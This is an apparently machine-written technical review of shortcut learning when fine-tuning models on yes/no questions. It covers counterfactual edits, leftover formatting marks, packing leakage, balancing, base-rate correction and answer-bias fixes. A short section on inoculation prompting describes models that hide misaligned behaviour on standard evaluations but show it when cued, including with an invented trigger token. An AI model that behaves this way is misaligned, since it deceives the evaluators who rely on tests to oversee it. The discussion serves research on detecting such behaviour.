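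Rewriting can leave traces even when people do it carefully. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. BERT learned to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to tell original from edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, its accuracy was at most 3 points higher than always giving the more common answer.

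A model that can recognise revised reviews could still use a shortcut, even if half of those reviews are positive. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative verdicts. Workers kept the word when they reversed the verdict, so in the revised reviews it is associated with positive ones. The word doesn't predict the verdict over the whole set, but a model that recognises revisions could treat it as negative in originals and positive in revisions. Kaushik and his co-authors ran their classifier test because of this worry. The test shows that the information needed to recognise revisions is available to BERT, but not that BERT used it.

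Model-written edits have similar problems. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked models to edit texts so that the models' own answers would change. For many combinations of model and dataset, successful and failed edits differed in length, so discarding the failures could change the average length of the rewritten half. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a stricter check for answers that a model rewrites to receive the opposite label. An auditing model compares the original and rewritten answers in both orders, and the developer keeps the pair only if both verdicts agree. This catches many failed rewrites and position effects, but a rewritten answer with a recognisable style could still pass.

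If truth and style coincide in the training data, a model will probably learn the style. In 2026, researchers tested how Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, handles features that coincide in training. In one case, they trained it to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, so both the language and the type of text predicted the category. They then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, where the two features point to different categories.

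| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, category X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, category Y |

The model put Spanish prose in category X and English code in category Y, so it had learned to sort by language. The researchers repeated this test with 663 pairs of features, drawn from a set of 37, and gave each feature a strength score. The difference between two features' scores correctly predicted which one a fine-tuned model would follow in 92% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores. Language and odd spelling were among the strongest features. Lying was among the weakest, and models followed emotional tone or the use of "I" instead. When lying was paired with emotional tone, the model labelled a passage by its tone even when every sentence was false.

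Truth was somewhat stronger as a feature in a model with 27 billion parameters, but still weak. Naming the intended feature in the prompt helped. Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data led the model to classify the other correctly in 69% of pairs, but this often failed for features such as lying. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of training runs ended with the model giving nearly every text the same label, even though the data contained two usable cues. The lead researcher was about 80% confident that the overall account was right, but expected at least one of the conclusions to be wrong.

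For framing pairs, the safest approach is to send true and false propositions through the same rewriting process, so that any traces it leaves appear in both. The developer can then use the audit's truth classifier to check for remaining differences, and test the fine-tuned model on cases where style and truth conflict, such as long false propositions and short true ones.

### When small edits teach too little

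Minimal edits remove many differences of style because the original and edited texts share most of their words. Researchers call the resulting dataset counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik and his co-authors found that it helped with film reviews. The table compares training on about 3,400 original reviews with training on a mixture of the same size, made up of originals and their revised versions. Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that, unlike BERT, was not first trained on a large body of general text.

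| Model and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| Bi-LSTM, mixture | 82% | 92% | 83% |
| BERT, originals only | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| BERT, mixture | 89% | 95% | 85% |

The gain on Amazon product reviews is the best evidence that the models learned something useful, since nobody had edited those reviews. BERT lost about 2 points on the original film reviews, probably because some of the old cues no longer worked.

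*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) showed how such data can narrow what a model learns. Suppose each false proposition about a library gives the wrong day but the right opening time. A model can learn to check only the day, and will then accept a proposition that gives the right day but the wrong time.

They explain this with a linear model in which several features are real evidence for the label. An edit changes one of these features and flips the label. The others stay the same in both copies, so they appear equally often with each label and look as useless as a spurious feature. In their example, the real and spurious evidence are equally strong, and training on the edited pairs gives a larger error than training on unedited data if the edited feature carries less than about 77% of the real evidence.

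They also tested RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. Each training set had 9,427 examples. In each edited set, 683 of these were questions that people had changed using one kind of edit. The columns show accuracy on test questions with each kind of edit.

| Edits in training | Negation | Single words | Phrases | Quantities | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 66% | 69% | 61% | 57% |
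| Negation | 73% | 63% | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| Single words | 64% | 77% | 81% | 71% | 67% |

Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation by 10 points but had little effect on accuracy for edited quantities. Accuracy on single-word and phrase edits fell slightly, by about as much as it varies between runs. Training on single-word edits improved accuracy on most other kinds of edits but hardly at all on negation, so a developer can't rely on varied propositions to teach a model about polarity.

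The harm was clearer in natural language inference. RoBERTa trained on examples edited by inserting words scored 55% on negation edits, compared with 69% after training on the same number of unedited examples. Edited data also strengthened an existing bias, because it raised the share of negated sentences labeled "contradiction". On a test designed to expose that bias, accuracy was 50% with edited data and 58% without. Writers who make propositions false by adding "not" would create the same problem in a set of framing pairs.

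Edited pairs seem most useful when data are scarce and the edits are varied. In Joshi and He's inference experiments, edited pairs outperformed ordinary examples only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000. This is consistent with the gain Singh and colleagues found with 800 paired statements. Adding more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even with the total fixed at 1,400 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage for edited pairs over a similar amount of ordinary data.

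Stronger models may also gain less. Training on edited data raised BERT's score on the different dataset by half a point but lowered the score of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, by almost 4 points. All of these models are old and small, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. A developer can still usefully copy the test by leaving one kind of falsehood, such as wrong opening times, out of training and measuring whether the model detects it.

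### Leftover marks in the text

Formatting can predict the label. Suppose a developer exports the "yes" questions and the "no" questions to separate files, and one export leaves a paragraph tag at the end of each question. Every framing pair then has the tag on only one question, so a model can answer every question from the tag alone.

Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, measured how strongly models come to depend on marks that appear in only one class of the training data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The rank sets that number. They inserted a random date into training reviews of only one class, then into all 25,000 test reviews.

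| Training data | Test reviews assigned to class 0 | Test reviews assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 only | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 only | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date was enough to make a working classifier give nearly the same answer to every input, and the date's position made little difference. When one item was added to half of the training texts, accuracy fell by about 4 points at adapter rank 1 and 11 points at rank 64. But when added items made up 10% of each affected text, a higher rank reduced the drop from about 2.5 points to just over 1. A small adapter is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

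*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) models the change to the weights as the sum of small pushes from all the examples, and splits each push into a part for the task and a part for the shortcut. The shortcut could be a register, a political slant or a persona that the developer's selection of examples has tied to the task. If each persona appears equally often with both answers, the pushes that link it to one answer should largely cancel. The paper presents the split as an assumption, and real training may not divide so neatly.

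To look for leftover marks, a developer can count the labels for each token, including punctuation, spaces and markup. The developer can also add a suspicious mark to every test question and count the answers again, which should not change.

Switching to another training method does not reliably remove shortcuts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation and KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. They trained 162 Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a shortcut. In some datasets, the correct answers in these examples always contained an unnecessary date or a particular word. In another, the accepted answer was always "no answer", a constant answer, and accuracy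 fell sharply when the share of such examples rose to 90%.

No method did best on every task. Ordinary fine-tuning often scored 40% to 48% on questions about documents, where the other two methods scored 30% to 34%, but it did worse in mathematics. The study trained no models without shortcuts, so a method could lead because it suits the task rather than because it resists shortcuts. Some models even scored higher with 90% shortcuts than with 10%.

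### When one question gives away the other

A model that has already seen one question in a framing pair and its answer can answer the other question by reversing that answer, without using the notice about the library's hours.

This can happen during training when software packs several short examples into one long sequence to save computation. *OPT-IML* (2022) describes sequences of 2,048 tokens in which each example could draw on the earlier ones. Adding an attention mask, which limits each token to information from its own example, improved both stability and performance. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) also found that such a mask was necessary to preserve accuracy. *Mixture-of-Instructions* (2024) reports that leakage between examples lowered performance on complex reasoning but could raise it on code and mathematics.

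None of these projects trained on framing pairs, so the size of the problem has to be calculated. A model that guesses the first answer in each pair, then reverses the correct first answer to get the second, scores 75%. Its average loss is about 0.347 nats, half the loss from always predicting 50%, so training favors this rule.

How often the rule applies depends on the order of the data. If 10,000 questions are shuffled at random and each sequence holds 50 of them, about 0.5% of pairs end up in the same sequence. If the file lists the two questions of each pair next to each other and is left unshuffled, nearly all pairs do. Some software also groups similar examples on purpose. *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) puts related examples in the same sequence, with a threshold that keeps out near-duplicates. The threshold's setting determines whether it would separate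 two questions that differ by one word.

Masking solves the problem in packed data by hiding the two questions from each other. In multi-turn conversations, earlier turns have to stay visible, so the developer should put the questions in separate conversations. Both can be in the same training batch as long as they are in separate sequences, where neither is visible from the other.

A developer can test whether a trained model is reversing its previous answer by showing it the first question with a deliberately wrong answer and then asking the second. A model that uses this shortcut will get the second question wrong, while one that reads the notice should still answer correctly. Other tests of pair accuracy should ask each question in a new conversation, because the shortcut could raise the score.

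### Templates that predict the answer

A developer who uses many templates can create another shortcut by accident. Suppose "Would it be correct that" introduces 14 true propositions and 6 false ones. A model that always answers "yes" to that template will be right 70% of the time, even if the whole set is evenly balanced between true and false propositions.

Chance alone makes one answer more common than the other for some templates. With 50 templates and 20 randomly chosen propositions for each, a model that memorises the more common answer for each template would score about 59% on average. The developer can prevent this by giving every template exactly 10 true and 10 false propositions.

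Training on more templates still helps once each one is balanced. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), it generally raised accuracy and made models less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. But Llama-3.2-1B did better with two templates than with three, apparently because the third was poor. On one test, it scored 19.5 points lower with the worst template than with the first.

A model trained on a single template can still learn a skill that carries over to other prompts. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, always with the same prompt template. The researchers then turned the prompt into a question, added an irrelevant sentence, or rewrote the parameters in a data format. Every fine-tuned model did better on its worst version of the prompt than the original model did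 on its best. The smallest Qwen models had the most trouble with the data format. But all the versions asked for the same thing, so this is weaker evidence about changing "true" to "false", which reverses the answer.

### Behaviour tied to the training format

A model that has learned the right rule may still apply it mainly in prompts that resemble its training data, which is called conditionalisation. For example, a model might answer "yes" to 80% of questions before fine-tuning on balanced labels. After fine-tuning, it might answer "yes" to 50% of them in the trained format, but to 78% when the same questions follow a different system prompt.

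The best evidence comes from work on inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model. They want the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it in general. But a fixed instruction can also make behaviour that the developer wants to keep depend on it.

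In one 2026 experiment, researchers trained a model on playful French replies, with the same irrelevant sentence in every prompt. When they tested it without any added sentence, the model showed neither habit. A fixed request for playfulness also suppressed the French, but using thousands of different wordings of that request restored most of it. The effect varied across the project's seven set-ups, and in one of them irrelevant sentences made the learned habits carry over better.

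A standard test can miss behaviour that depends on the format, so a model with a perfect score in one format may behave very differently in another. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained in several different ways showed no misaligned behaviour on standard evaluations but did show it when the prompt contained cues from the training data. The paper describes its set-up as small and artificial.

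A model trained to behave a certain way only when given a cue may still do so when the prompt negates that cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used an invented token as the cue for misaligned behaviour. Prompts that negated the cue often still produced the behaviour, as did English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. This suggests that in framing pairs, a familiar phrase could trigger a trained answer even when another word in the prompt reverses the phrase's meaning.

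Similar wording is only a rough guide to where a trained behaviour will appear. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activations of Qwen2.5 models just before they replied. Suppressed behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that produced activations close to those from training. Similarity of activations predicted its return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation and covers two behaviours. If it holds more widely, a developer who changes only a few words may effectively still be testing the training format.

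To test for conditionalisation, where the model improves only in the format it was trained on, the developer therefore has to change more than the question template. The developer can remove the system prompt, put the question at the end of a long conversation, or ask for a sentence instead of one word. In each format, the developer should measure the share of "yes" answers and pair accuracy before and after fine-tuning. If both improve only in the trained format, the training set needs more varied formats, each balanced between positive and negative framings and between true and false propositions.

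## When is balancing the wrong remedy, and what can replace it?

Each new format or template is one more thing to balance, and some researchers doubt that developers can ever balance everything. They start from the strict standard in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) that no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, since the writer may have negated it or meant it sarcastically. Under this standard, half of the reviews containing "amazing" would be negative.

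Human writers rarely produce such data. Suppose a writer discards a share *r* of the negative examples that contain a certain word. Then 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with that word are positive, or 67% if *r* is one half. Collecting more examples from the same writer makes this imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it.

Gardner and colleagues also calculated when small edits remove such a bias. Under strong assumptions, the edited copies are balanced if changing any given word changes the label about half the time. In edited questions from BoolQ, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word still predicted the label. In edited film reviews, the label changed every time, and the copies had as many biased words as the originals.

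The label also always changes in framing pairs, but the calculation covers only the edited copies. Across the whole set, a word's bias in the positive questions cancels its bias in the negative ones, unless the developer later samples more from one half.

### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words can't be enough. In their example with "very good" and "not good", no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the label for each word pair, and it can then only guess the label for "good" alone. Removing this shortcut requires balancing word pairs too, and the same argument then applies to longer combinations.

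Balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn, which they show with the exclusive-or.

| First input | Second input | Correct label | Label of the copy added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the copies included, every pair of inputs has each label once, so no rule can score above 50%. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a data set between the two extremes can have no shortcuts but still enough signal to learn from.

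With framing pairs, neither the truth of the proposition nor the framing of the question predicts the label alone. Only their combination does, and learning that combination is the task itself. The developer can stop balancing there because they know which combination they want the model to learn. Nobody knows this for all the words inside the propositions, and those words cause most of the artefacts that survive balancing. The argument against balancing therefore applies to its use as a cure for every shortcut, and much less to its use against a constant answer.

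Their other objection is that models need default assumptions. When they wrote in 2022, a model asked who the president of the United States is should have answered Joe Biden, unless the context pointed to 2019 or to a television series. Balancing the data so that the question no longer predicts the usual answer would remove a useful default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where developers have good reason to remove the default.

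Flipping the framing does not affect this kind of knowledge. A model can still learn that elephants are taller than zebras if it must answer "yes" to one version of the question and "no" to the other. The objection applies more strongly to truth balance, which teaches the model that a proposition is as likely to be false as true. That may be a bad default where the model will be used.

Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often balancing helps. They trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, first with one hospital's data and then with a second hospital's added. Because diseases were more common at some hospitals than others, a model could partly predict the disease by recognising the hospital. Each model's score was its lowest accuracy among four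 groups, the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital.

Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 cases. Making the disease equally common at both hospitals then improved it in 45 of the 47, although only 33 of those models beat the one trained on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where the extra data had helped, balancing lowered the score in 26, probably because the researchers balanced by discarding X-rays. Framing pairs avoid this problem because they add questions instead of discarding them, but a developer who reaches truth balance by discarding true propositions still faces it.

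### When "yes" is rare

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "Is this statement wrong?" about entries in a library guide, using equal numbers of wrong and correct statements. The model flags 90% of the wrong statements and 10% of the correct ones. In the real guide, only 2% of statements are wrong.

| | Balanced test | Real guide |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong statements | 5,000 | 200 |
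| Wrong statements flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Correct statements flagged | 500 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 16% |

The model is equally good at the task in both columns, but in the real guide about five of every six flags are false alarms.

The developer can correct for this without retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the standard rule, which is to multiply each answer's probability by its true share divided by its share in training, then rescale the results to sum to one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the products are 0.9 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.036 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.98/0.5 = 0.196 for "no". The corrected probability of "yes" is 0.036/0.232, or about 16%.

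The corrected probability reaches 50% only when the model's original figure is 98%, so 98% is the new cut-off if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag anything with a corrected probability above 10%, which corresponds to an original figure of about 84%. Raising the cut-off always means missing more errors, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as on the true rate.

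With framing pairs, the sign of the correction depends on the framing. If 2% of propositions are true, the developer subtracts 3.89 from the logit of "yes" relative to "no" for questions that begin "Is it true that", since ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, and adds 3.89 for questions that begin "Is it false that". Shifting "yes" the same way for both would make the answers to one framing worse.

The rule assumes that wrong statements look the same in training and in use. If a language model wrote the false half of the training set, real errors may look different, and changing the cut-off won't correct for that difference.

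Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show in *HALLMARK* how large the effect can be with real detectors. They asked models to find invented references in a benchmark where 54% of the entries were faulty. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the faulty entries but also flagged 41% of the valid ones. At those rates, about 71% of its flags are correct on the benchmark, but only 4% would be correct if 2% of references were faulty, a share they consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught just 48% of the faulty entries, but about 16% of its flags would be correct at that 2% rate because it rarely flagged valid references. Balanced training didn't cause these false alarms, since nobody had fine-tuned the models for the task, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors trained on balanced data.

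### Does balanced training cause the false alarms?

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* by predicting whether ovarian tumours were malignant. In their training set, 518 of the 2,695 tumours were. A model trained on the data as collected, with a risk cut-off of 50%, found about 30% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. After the data were balanced, the model found around 70% of the malignant tumours but cleared only about 76% of the benign ones. Keeping the original data and lowering the cut-off to 19% had nearly the same effect.

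All versions ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, but the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk. Changing the odds from 518:2,177 to 1:1 should raise every prediction by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44 logits, and the measured overestimates were between 1.32 and 1.50. A doctor who relied on those probabilities would send too many women for surgery.

Findings differ somewhat on how easily such probabilities can be repaired. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of work on a popular balancing method, cites simulations from 2025 in which recalibration did not always succeed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that a single recalibration step on held-out data was enough for models built from decision trees.

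For fine-tuning language models, it seems safer to balance the training data and correct for the true rate afterwards than to train on unbalanced labels and move the cut-off. The tumour models, which had three inputs, learned the same ranking with or without balancing, so the imbalance affected little besides the cut-off. But a language model can settle on a constant answer instead of learning the task, which leaves no useful ranking for a new cut-off to recover.

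The true rate is often unknown, but the developer can estimate it from unlabelled cases. If the library model flags 11.6% of the guide, the estimated rate is (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 2%. This estimate is unreliable when errors are rare. If the true rate were 2% but the real false-alarm rate were 9% instead of the assumed 10%, the formula would give less than 1%. A small sample can also produce a negative rate. Sipka and colleagues avoid negative rates by choosing the most probable value between 0% and 100%.

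Another method starts from the training rate, corrects every probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) showed that this works better if the developer first removes any systematic bias towards one answer from the model's probabilities.

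### Correcting the answer probabilities

A similar correction can remove a model's preference for an answer word without retraining. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, take about 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer and average the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" separately. For every new question, they subtract each average from the corresponding log-probability and choose the answer with the higher result. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

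| Questions | Base model, before | Base model, after | Instruction-trained, before | Instruction-trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories (bAbI), yes/no | 59.0% | 87.9% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Arithmetic, yes/no | 74.2% | 86.6% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Properties of things (COMPS), yes/no | 79.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations (EWoK), yes/no | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
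| Science exams (MMLU), four options | 52.1% | 52.3% | 56.5% | 56.1% |

On the short stories, the base model gave the same answer about 91% of the time before the correction and about 51% after it. Its accuracy rose by 29 points without any training, so the model already contained the information needed for many of the answers. The exam scores hardly changed because the models were much less biased toward any one of the four letters.

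The correction rarely carries over to another data set, model or prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. By that standard, 22% of transfers to another data set succeeded, as did 10% of transfers to another model or prompt. This fits *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

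Methods that need no labels are riskier. One estimates the model's preference from an empty question such as "N/A". It raised the base model's score on the short stories by 12 points but lowered its exam scores by 10 to 14. Another estimates the preference by averaging over a batch of real questions. It gained 26.5 points on the short stories, nearly as much as RBCorr. But if the correct answer to 98% of the batch is "no", subtracting the average would remove part of the correct signal along with the bias.

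All of these methods need access to the answer probabilities, and most assume a one-token answer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to longer answers. The idea works less well in diffusion language models, which write text by repeatedly filling in blanks. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) applied a correction at each step and repaired only 4 of 96 conditions.

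A fixed shift also can't teach a model a skill it lacks. If a model ignores "Is it false that", it will still make opposite errors on the two framings after a shift makes "yes" less probable on every question.

### Adjusting the attention heads behind a "no"

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, change the model itself, but only a small part of it. A model's attention is divided among many units called heads. When the instructions offer "Yes" and "No" as answers, some heads give more weight to "No" whatever the question. The researchers score each head by multiplying its total attention on the two words by the logarithm of the ratio of its attention on "No" to its attention on "Yes", then adding up the results over the positions after the instructions. A high score means the head attends strongly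 to the options and favours "No".

They then fine-tune up to 30 of the highest-scoring heads, one at a time, on questions where the model knew the fact but wrongly answered "no". Every label in this training set is "yes", so a constant answer would fit the set perfectly. To guard against that, they undo any change that raises the score and stop once the score falls to the level seen on questions the model already answered correctly.

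| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Yes" cases found before | "Yes" cases found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 87.1% | 87.7% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue (linked facts) | 72.0% | 75.7% | 55.5% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 64.9% | 70.7% | 41.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH (mathematics) | 56.3% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 87.4% |
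| Mistral 7B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 50.1% | 51.2% | 16.3% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, by at most 6 points. The method helped most where a bias toward "no" had masked the model's knowledge. On the mathematics questions, it mostly replaced one bias with another. Mistral's published scores imply that its share of "yes" answers on GSM8K rose from about 16% to about 77%, while its accuracy stayed close to chance. Yu and colleagues point to the rise in F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.25 to 0.62, but always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on a balanced set.

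Later work supports the link between these heads and the bias. Song and colleagues found that offering "I don't know" as an answer lowered the attention score in Llama and Qwen and raised it in Mistral, and that the bias towards "no" fell or rose with the score in each model. This is a correlation in three small models, so it doesn't show that the heads are the only cause.

### Free-text answers and reweighting

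An open question, such as "When does the library open on Sundays?", can't be answered with "yes" or "no". Yu and colleagues tested their adjusted models on the original open questions and found almost no change. On MuSiQue, for example, Llama scored 59.4% before the adjustment and 59.6% after, so the lean towards "no" had probably lowered the models' scores little in that format. Huang's models also made a clear choice in nearly all of their free-text replies.

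Open questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing. Mistral solved 12.6% of the GSM8K problems in free text, but scored 50.1% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was right. Checking an answer is a different task from finding one, though 50.1% is what guessing would give. However, someone or something has to grade free-text replies, and Yu and colleagues used GPT-4. If the system needs a fixed choice, listing the options as "(A) Yes (B) No" is a smaller change. Song and colleagues found that it usually reduced the bias towards "no" and raised the F1 score in three of their four models.

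Reweighting keeps the format and all the examples but changes how much each one counts in the loss. With 90 "yes" questions and 10 "no" questions, the developer gives each "no" nine times the weight, and a constant answer then does no better than it would on an even split. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which reweighting performed about as well as discarding examples, given enough tuning. Reweighting creates the same base-rate problem as any other balancing. It also can't supply missing examples, so a set with no negative questions still won't teach a model about negative framing.

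Developers can also reweight the training data to match a new rate instead of an even one. Sipka and colleagues report that retraining with such weights did worse than correcting the outputs of a well-calibrated model. Correcting the outputs also takes less work, because the developer can repeat it whenever the rate changes without retraining the model.

### Choosing a remedy

These remedies all assume that the developer knows what the shortcut is. For unknown shortcuts, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend more varied training contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. With only two labels to choose from, the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence. They also suggest replacing a large fine-tuning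 set with a few examples in the prompt, which gives the model fewer accidental patterns to learn, although it may already have learned some in pretraining.

| Situation | Remedy that fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut, data still open to change | Framing pairs with truth balance | Propositions with exact opposites |
| Known imbalance, no new examples available | Reweighting | Some examples of every kind |
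| "Yes" is rare or very common in use | Corrected probabilities and a new cut-off | The true rate, or an estimate of it |
| Finished model prefers an answer word, format fixed | RBCorr | Answer probabilities and about 100 balanced questions in the same format |
| Model knows the facts but leans towards "no", weights open to change | Adjusting attention heads | A check that it doesn't start to lean towards "yes" |
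| Answer format open to change | Free text or fuller answer options | A reliable way to grade replies |
| Unknown shortcut | Varied contexts, abstention or few-shot prompting | Tests on data from a different source |

Several rows can apply to the same system. The developer of the library model could train it on framing pairs, use RBCorr to remove any remaining preference for "yes", and then set the cut-off to suit a guide in which 2% of statements are wrong. The cut-off has to be set after RBCorr is applied, because RBCorr would otherwise remove the adjustment for the true rate as if it were a bias.
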